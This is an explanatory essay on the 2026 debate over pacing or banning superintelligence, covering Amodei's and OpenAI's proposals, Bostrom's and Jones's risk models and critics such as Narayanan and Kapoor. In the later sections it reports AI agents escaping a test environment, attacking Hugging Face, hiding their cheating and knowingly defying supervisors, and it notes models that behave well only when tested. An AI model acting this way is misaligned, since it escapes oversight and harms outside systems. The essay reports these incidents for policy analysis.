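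Embedded evaluators come first because the other steps depend on trust. A company that promised to slow down could keep training in secret, and its rivals would have no way to know. Evaluators working inside the company could check whether it had kept its promise. They would also report incidents and examine both the finished model and how it was trained. Examining the training helps if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

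Competition law generally stops rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination among them would need government support.

International coordination is the hardest step, and the plan may depend on it more than Amodei suggests. He hopes to gain a year or two, but he says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless China slowed too or the lead grew.

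Amodei wants to widen democracies' lead over China. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centers. He would also tighten security around model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. If these measures failed and China declined to cooperate, democracies could slow down only for as long as they were willing to lose ground to China.

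### Five principles for legislation

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a US law based on five principles. They would apply to all frontier companies, including Anthropic:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents, and would share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
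2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a model's release, its training or its internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Companies would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have to safety practices and risk controls.
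4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for example by blocking models that reach certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Several of these rules apply before a company sells anything, which matters because a model can do AI research or break out of its test environment long before it has a customer. The speed limit restricts what a company may do with a new model, whereas the pacing rule could prevent the company from building it.

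Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, strongly agrees on both points.

Passing such a law could take a long time. Amodei compared political institutions in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed.

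### What Anthropic has done without a law

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six people received company equipment and office space. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

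Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory. He has some reason to call the delay substantial, since he says US companies usually lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is up to a quarter of that.

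The delay looks smaller when measured against the speed of development. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and worked at METR's doubled speed for the rest, it would still advance nearly 1.8 times as far as in a full year at the old speed. The real slowdown is probably even smaller, because the delay affects only pretraining.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step toward a speed limit (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait gives staff time to examine a model before it helps design its successor. It disrupts the company's research little, since the previous model can continue that work in the meantime.

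### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), they say that keeping people in control is both the reason to continue building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose two principles:

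1. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people.
2. Developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold of capability.

The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. They say every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

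They argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond people's control if they cannot understand it. If such a system drew up a national budget that no economist could follow, ministers could reject it and the system would obey, but they would have no basis for their decision and might soon approve whatever it produced. This idea of control is broader than being able to correct a system or shut it down, and it also covers part of the fear of displacement.

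The argument also helps explain where Altman and Brockman would put the first threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the threshold would depend on monitorability, or how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing and why. Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

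Like the conditional ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, the requirement to demonstrate safeguards puts the burden of proof on developers. But OpenAI's proposal would let work continue up to each threshold, so its effect depends largely on how high the thresholds are and who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that their proposal amounts to having no limits.

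OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment.

A company can reasonably let society decide where to set the limit. That does not excuse the lack of an enforcer, because even a provisional limit needs someone to check that it is followed. Amodei's outline is stronger on enforcement because it would let a government block training. But a regulator could not apply terms such as "unacceptable risk" and "significantly greater capabilities" until somebody defined them.

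### Brakes designed by the companies that need them

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, objects to who is making these proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when the September essay appeared, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way.

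The share sale, the largest initial public offering on record, went ahead on November 19 and raised $81 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious threat to the business.

Karpf's more practical objection is about the evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the state requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Outside evaluators at an AI company work beside people who earn far more, and Karpf expects many of them to apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

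Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar case against METR in particular, arguing that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges doubts that METR's evaluators would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

METR's first results under the new arrangement partly support the critics. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing,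 and it reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, and acknowledges there is no settled way to fund them. Amodei replies more broadly that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that failed to regulate itself could endanger the public. The law he outlines would answer much of Karpf's objection because it would let officials block Anthropic's own models. Until a government passes a similar law, Anthropic can still decide how much its evaluators see and publish.

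### Whether racing to the top speeds up the race

Amodei uses an argument he calls the "Race to the Top" to explain why a company so worried about AI builds it. He argues that if a company develops AI carefully and still succeeds commercially, it shows others that they could do the same, and competition for staff and customers then pushes them to copy its safety practices. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

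This anecdote comes from someone with a stake in the conclusion, but other evidence also suggests that such practices can spread. Within weeks of the September essay, other companies joined Anthropic in a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, though government pressure may have mattered more than Anthropic's example.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this draws its rivals into both races. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a leading company has more influence on the others but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

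Amodei also says that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. That weakens the case for staying in the lead, because Anthropic could fall back somewhat and keep part of its influence while putting less pressure on everyone else. It is hard to know how much Anthropic has sped up the industry, since its rivals had strong reasons to hurry anyway. But he now believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, so by his own reasoning, losing even a few months would do serious harm.

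## The case for building it soon

Delaying superintelligence for Amodei's extra year or two of safety work would also be dangerous if superintelligence could prevent many of the deaths that would occur in that time. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and disease, so roughly 124 million would die during a two-year delay.

Despite his earlier warnings about superintelligence, Bostrom develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and points out that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He compares the choice to heart surgery in which the patient may die, but without which the disease will be fatal.

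In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only how long and how well people alive today will live. He regards this as one part of a fuller moral view, and he wrote in reply to a critic under the paper's online version that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance".

### Bostrom's simplest calculation

Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability p of killing everyone at once, and otherwise leads to medicine that stops aging. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. With superintelligence, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching is then better for people now alive if

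(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

If p is 10%, the left side is 1,260 years. Even if p is 90%, it is 140 years. The two sides are equal when p is about 97%, so by this measure people should prefer an immediate launch to never launching unless extinction is nearly certain.

The answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

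The 97% figure for the highest acceptable risk also depends on counting a year of life many centuries away as much as next year. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3%, so each year counts about 3% less than the one before. Under his formulas, 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, which lowers the highest acceptable risk to 44%.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, without discounting, is

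t = ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)] / r

Here p is the risk of extinction if people launched superintelligence today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The annual death rate is m before launch (2.5%) and n afterwards (0.07%). If the formula gives zero or less, the best time to launch is now.

If the starting risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting one year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. It also gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Those deaths only count as a loss in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is also about 2 points. The gain is barely larger than the loss, and the best delay is only eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the first year's gain is about 5 points and the loss is little more than 1, so the best delay is over nine years.

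The table gives some of Bostrom's results. In the last column, he keeps the 3% discount rate but also assumes that life after launch is twice as good and that people are somewhat averse to risk.

| Starting risk | Risk removed per year | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting | Best delay, with better lives and risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none |
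| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 20% | 1% | none | none | 4 days |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting the future favors a longer delay because it shrinks the benefit of living for centuries much more than it shrinks the harm of dying soon. Risk aversion also favors a longer delay, while the prospect of better lives favors a shorter one.

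The table assumes mild risk aversion. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and a doubled lifespan, but would accept it if the prize were 2.6 times their lifespan, measured in discounted years of good life. Many people would surely refuse that too. Bostrom took this level of risk aversion from research in health economics, which offers little evidence about how people would value living for many centuries.

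These results sometimes favor waiting. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two of work match the rows with fast safety progress. If he is right and the starting risk is 20%, Bostrom's model supports a delay of more than two years.

Slow safety progress often has the opposite effect, because waiting then achieves little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so companies should pause as soon as possible. Under Bostrom's calculation, the same belief can be a reason to launch at once, because the calculation doesn't require the risk to become small. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and the assumptions in the last column, the best time to launch is when the chance that everyone will die is still 21%.

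### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's more complex models divide the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after AGI is built, when they can study the real system and use it in their work.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI arrives, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before slowing down again. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If people could also speed up the work leading to AGI, the best choice would be to skip the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's phrase for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing.

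In another scenario, he includes repeated safety tests, which lengthen the average pause by a year and a half but lower the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

Hurrying to AGI is much easier than pausing once it is reached. Companies are already hurrying, but the pause would come when the commercial and military rewards for continuing were greatest. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it might not be able to pause for 1.3 years without being overtaken. If people hurried to AGI and then failed to pause, they would lose the safety work they could have done both before AGI and during the pause. The rates of 70% and 25% are also assumptions, and no one can measure the real rates until AGI exists.

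### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that using AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States historically, but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People have to decide how long to keep using it.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. If a year of using AI carries that risk but raises consumption by 10%, people should start using it. As they grow richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

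How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which economists measure with a number called gamma. A higher gamma means extra money loses value faster as people get richer.

- If gamma is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction along the way.
- If gamma is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, and accept a 4% risk.
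- If gamma is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years and accept a 2% risk.

If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should not use AI at all in any of these cases, because the loss starts at 12% while the gain is still 10%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so no one can use the model to decide when to stop. It is useful for showing how much that decision depends on attitudes to risk.

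### Why longer lives change Jones's answer

Jones also considers a one-time gamble in which people adopt AI and either die immediately or enjoy its benefits from then on. The table shows the highest chance of extinction they should accept. The normal lifespan in this model is 100 years, and the last column shows the results if it doubles to 200.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan |
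|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When gamma, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good money can make a year of life, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk of extinction. Longer lives avoid that limit because they add years. Jones writes that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units".

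The last column follows from how the model discounts the future. A 1% death rate and a 1% discount rate together reduce the future's value by 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That benefit alone would exactly offset a 25% risk of extinction, and faster growth adds only a little when gamma is 2 or 3.

Jones applies risk aversion to money but not to years of life. Anyone who would value a second century of life less than the first should accept less risk than his figures suggest. For people at least moderately averse to risk, then, wealth is a weak reason to risk extinction, and the case for building superintelligence soon rests mostly on medicine.

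### If slower routes bring the same cures

Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, but most supporters of pacing want to build superintelligence eventually. Suppose a slower, perfectly safe route would give people the same 1,400-year lives ten years later. At Bostrom's death rate, about 22% of people now alive would die before then. An immediate launch would then be better for the average person only if its risk of extinction were below about 21%. If the delay were five years, the limit would be 11%.

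So someone who thinks that racing adds ten percentage points of risk should favor racing only if it brings the cures more than four years sooner. Racing might do that, but arguing that it would is far harder than arguing that building superintelligence is better than never building it.

Less powerful AI might provide many of the cures. Amodei hopes for most of them within a decade, and says AI progress "will still seem fast" after the slowdown he wants. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients around the world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would probably need trials too, although he models the death rate as falling as soon as the superintelligence launches. A long wait for treatments would hurt the old and the ill most, and they have the most to gain from hurrying.

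Bostrom agrees that medical progress without AGI could change his answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, because most people alive today could still expect to benefit from it.

### If future generations count

In earlier work from 2003, Bostrom made a strong argument for patience. He showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and future people count as much as present ones. For example, if humanity could survive for another million years, a ten-year delay would use up 0.001% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points.

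Waiting until superintelligence poses no risk could be a mistake, because other dangers could end humanity first and superintelligence might remove some of them. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, estimated that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he called any such figure very speculative. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. The interests of whoever decides to launch may therefore differ from those of humanity as a whole.

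Jones finds that if AI makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this effect comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

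This again compares using AI now with never using it. If later generations could still have the longer lives after a delay, they would lose little by waiting, while hurrying would put everything they stand to gain at risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden extended Jones's model to allow pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing was best in some cases.

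A commenter on Bostrom's paper objects that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result. The objection is a good reason to avoid deciding the question solely by a calculation about existing people, but Bostrom does not propose doing that.

### If some people take the risk and others benefit

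Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, but a company that launched it would be choosing for everyone, not only for itself as a patient does. Bostrom replies that an analysis of the risks can inform a decision without settling who should make it. That is fair, but the comparison still makes the risk look more acceptable than it is, because most of the people exposed to it would not have agreed to it.

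People would also disagree about when to launch superintelligence. With a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's approach implies that a person with 60 years left should accept up to about a 34% risk rather than have no launch at all, and a person with six years left up to 84%. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay. He adds that old people may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

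People's views need not match their calculated interests. At 58, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström should be more willing than most people to take the gamble, but in *Full speed ahead* he finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who survives receives the new medicine. If half the world could not get it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 720 years, and the average person should still accept a risk of up to 94%. Yet the excluded half would be risking their lives without benefiting. The poor, who may have the most to gain from superintelligence, have the least power to make sure they receive their share. Bostrom acknowledges that people in the country that builds superintelligence might benefit more, but leaves the subject aside.

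In Bostrom's simplest calculation, loss of control matters only if it shortens people's lives, so a superintelligence that took power and kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years would count as a complete success.

### The accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and their case relies less on calculation than on distrust of people who would slow it down. The best known is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowdown would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Bostrom's analysis doesn't support such a sweeping claim, since a delay that makes extinction less likely can save more people than die because of it.

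In an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen described the fear of AI as a moral panic like the panics over many earlier inventions. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, similarly told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic".

Many past alarms about technology were mistaken, which is a good reason to ask for evidence. But people were right to worry about asbestos and leaded gasoline, and the ozone layer began to recover because governments acted on scientists' warnings. The historical record also can't include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it.

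### Whether regulation protects the leading companies

Andreessen also argues that large AI companies support regulation because it would shield them from new competitors. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear for the same purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks thinks the two companies should slow down if they want to, without asking for anything in return. Sacks wants product liability, rather than government approval, to keep AI companies careful.

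The worry that rules would favor incumbents is most convincing for licenses and paperwork, because large companies can afford lawyers more easily than small ones can. It applies less to limits on capability. If no company could build models above a certain level, slower companies could catch up, and the leaders would lose part of their advantage.

Liability can make companies more careful about accidents they can afford to pay for. It works badly for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction. It also usually takes effect only after someone has been harmed, whereas safety rules can stop a company from taking the risk.

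The Trump administration relies largely on AI companies' own restraint. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" when its leaders signed the White House accord. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report concerns only one company, but self-policing is supposed to prevent this kind of failure.

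### Whether a pause would do more harm than good

Some accelerationists think that a pause would in practice be permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would scare them off. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its recent delay, which suggests that investors can tolerate a short one, though a ban lasting decades would be a much harder test.

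Others argue that a ban would fail to stop the work. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (Mindplex, 2025) predicts that research would move to China, rogue states and criminals, and that only a good superintelligence could protect people from a bad one. That defense works only if someone can build a good one, which is the point in dispute. The writer also believes that humanity has a duty to create superintelligent "mind children", but only hopes that ordinary humans will remain relevant. Not all supporters of superintelligence, then, want it for its cures.

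An effective ban might require oppressive policing. Andreessen imagines a world government that monitors every computer, and Bostrom also warns that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Bostrom adds that a national pause with a military exemption could give control of AI to people with less oversight and more interest in destructive uses. He prefers a pause in which the leading company gives up some of its lead, because such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up.

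Training a frontier model now takes large data centers full of specialized chips, so a government could slow the most advanced work without watching every computer. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware, and Bostrom warns that after a long enough pause, people might be able to run a superintelligence on consumer machines. To keep a ban working for decades, governments might have to monitor ever smaller computers or restrict research into better algorithms, which could bring enforcement closer to what Andreessen fears.

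## The case that the question is wrongly put

People who want to ban, pace or hurry superintelligence all assume that it is a definite thing a company could one day build. Some critics reject that assumption because they think superintelligence is a confused idea or a distant prospect, and that governments that plan around it will prepare for the wrong problem.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but remained under human control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, and they regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

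The word "normal" has caused enough confusion that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had to explain that it does not mean mundane or predictable. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan seems to expect AI to develop gradually, over a few decades, into something that can replace people in much of what they do. The objection is fair, since electricity, a normal technology, never developed that ability.

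Narayanan and Kapoor base their timescale on three stages:

1. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models (neural networks trained mainly on text).
2. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods.
3. Adoption is the decision by people and organizations to use the products, after which they gradually change how they work.

Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming to illustrate the stages. Language models were the invention, AI code editors were a product, and people with no training now use these editors to make simple apps. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program still has to test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators, and a more capable model does little to speed up those steps.

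The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence against this view than they might seem. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. The proof shows that invention can move very fast, but it gives little indication of how soon hospitals will change. Even the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is too dangerous to treat as normal, agrees that its effects on jobs have so far been slow.

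But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to change. AI research is another exception, because a frontier company is the first user of its own models and can immediately use a new one to help develop its successor.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff and saw no need to plan for one. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He added that this possibility did not worry him much. It is still a large exception, since several companies are trying to automate AI research.

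### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" obscures the difference between "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do, and power is how far it can change the world. If people decide what an AI system may access, it can become far more capable without becoming more powerful. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

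*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* applies the same distinction to people. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of his government, not because he reasons better than everyone else.

Ability doesn't automatically bring authority, but an AI system can use its abilities to take power that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents did this when they escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July, as Riemer and Peter (2026) recount in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. More than a thousand agents took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

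After this incident, nobody can assume that people will keep control simply by declining to hand it over to AI, although breaking into a company's computers is far less than running a country. People also hand over control willingly, because an assistant that can send emails and spend money is more useful than one that can't.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Thompson's view of the risks prompted Kapoor and Narayanan to explain their policy in more detail. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal and concluded that it is not. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that three features make a government measure extraordinary:

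- It restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

They don't rule such measures out, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want.

They prefer resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Against cyberattacks, they would pay people to report software flaws and use AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because an attacker needs much more than instructions. These defenses help whether or not the attacker used AI.

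Kapoor and Narayanan consider nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, a fragile policy. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, but they see no comparable bottleneck for AI, and they say rivals can match the best models within months. A single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the policy, and a society that had relied on it would be badly prepared. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some, though encryption later made online banking possible.

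The attack on Hugging Face partly supports them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that Hugging Face could not defend itself with OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models and had to use Chinese ones, because the Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. The limits hampered the victim but did nothing to stop the attack, which began in a test inside OpenAI. This is a good argument against restricting what defenders can use, but also for rules about what companies do before release.

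Kapoor and Narayanan's case is mainly about misuse, and parts of it do not carry over to loss of control. Encryption software does not break into anything by itself, as an escaped AI system might. If a company's own system escaped, the company would be directly responsible, so restricting the company would not burden an innocent party. Resilience also depends on society being able to recover from a failure and learn from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this would be possible with a superintelligence. Repairing hospital computers is worthwhile whoever is right, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

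Narayanan now favors something stronger than resilience for fully automated AI self-improvement. In a September 2026 Substack note, he wrote that people do not have to supervise every task as long as they have enough points of oversight in the whole process. Fully automated self-improvement could remove those points. He called it a "more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or the amount of compute a company uses, although he saw no sign that an intelligence explosion was near.

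That was before the Riemann proof, but it already brought Narayanan close to the speed limit Amodei wants. It also has a practical advantage over a ban on superintelligence, since an inspector could check whether people still direct a company's research without deciding how intelligent its models are. The inspector would need to make sure those people understood the work and were not just approving it.

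### Whether intelligence is a single scale

The "super" in "superintelligent" suggests a scale on which a machine could surpass people. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* rejects this idea and distinguishes the ability to learn from the ability to act. A child may know little but learn quickly, while an expert with a certain kind of amnesia can do a great deal but learn nothing new. AI developers usually separate the two as well, training a model before deploying it. A model could therefore be highly skilled without being able to rewrite itself.

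Performance is also hard to reduce to one number. To rank a brilliant mathematician with terrible political judgment against a shrewd politician who can't do algebra, someone has to decide how much each skill counts, and there is no correct answer. Alexandr Wang's warning about AI that is "1000x smarter" than people, quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), has the same problem, because nobody has a unit for measuring how many times smarter one thing is than another.

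This objection applies less to Bostrom's definition, which compares AI with people field by field. A system that outperformed the best people in every field would be ahead no matter how anyone weighted the fields. The definition is unclear when a system is ahead in most fields but behind in several, because its "nearly all" does not specify how many exceptions are allowed.

An AI system could be dangerous without being superintelligent. One that was superhuman only at hacking and AI research might be harder to control than one slightly better than people at everything. Legislators who accept this point would name the abilities that worry them and test for each separately.

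### LeCun's doubts about current methods

Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, but he does not share their fears. He believes that intelligence requires a "world model", which predicts the results of actions and so can be used for planning. A machine would have to learn this model from video, sound and other data as well as text. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the expectation that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has a stake in this view because his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

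In a July speech, LeCun acknowledged that language models can write code and pass the bar exam, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and data from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). After the Riemann proof, he joked that an AI that still can't drive is a strange kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, 2026).

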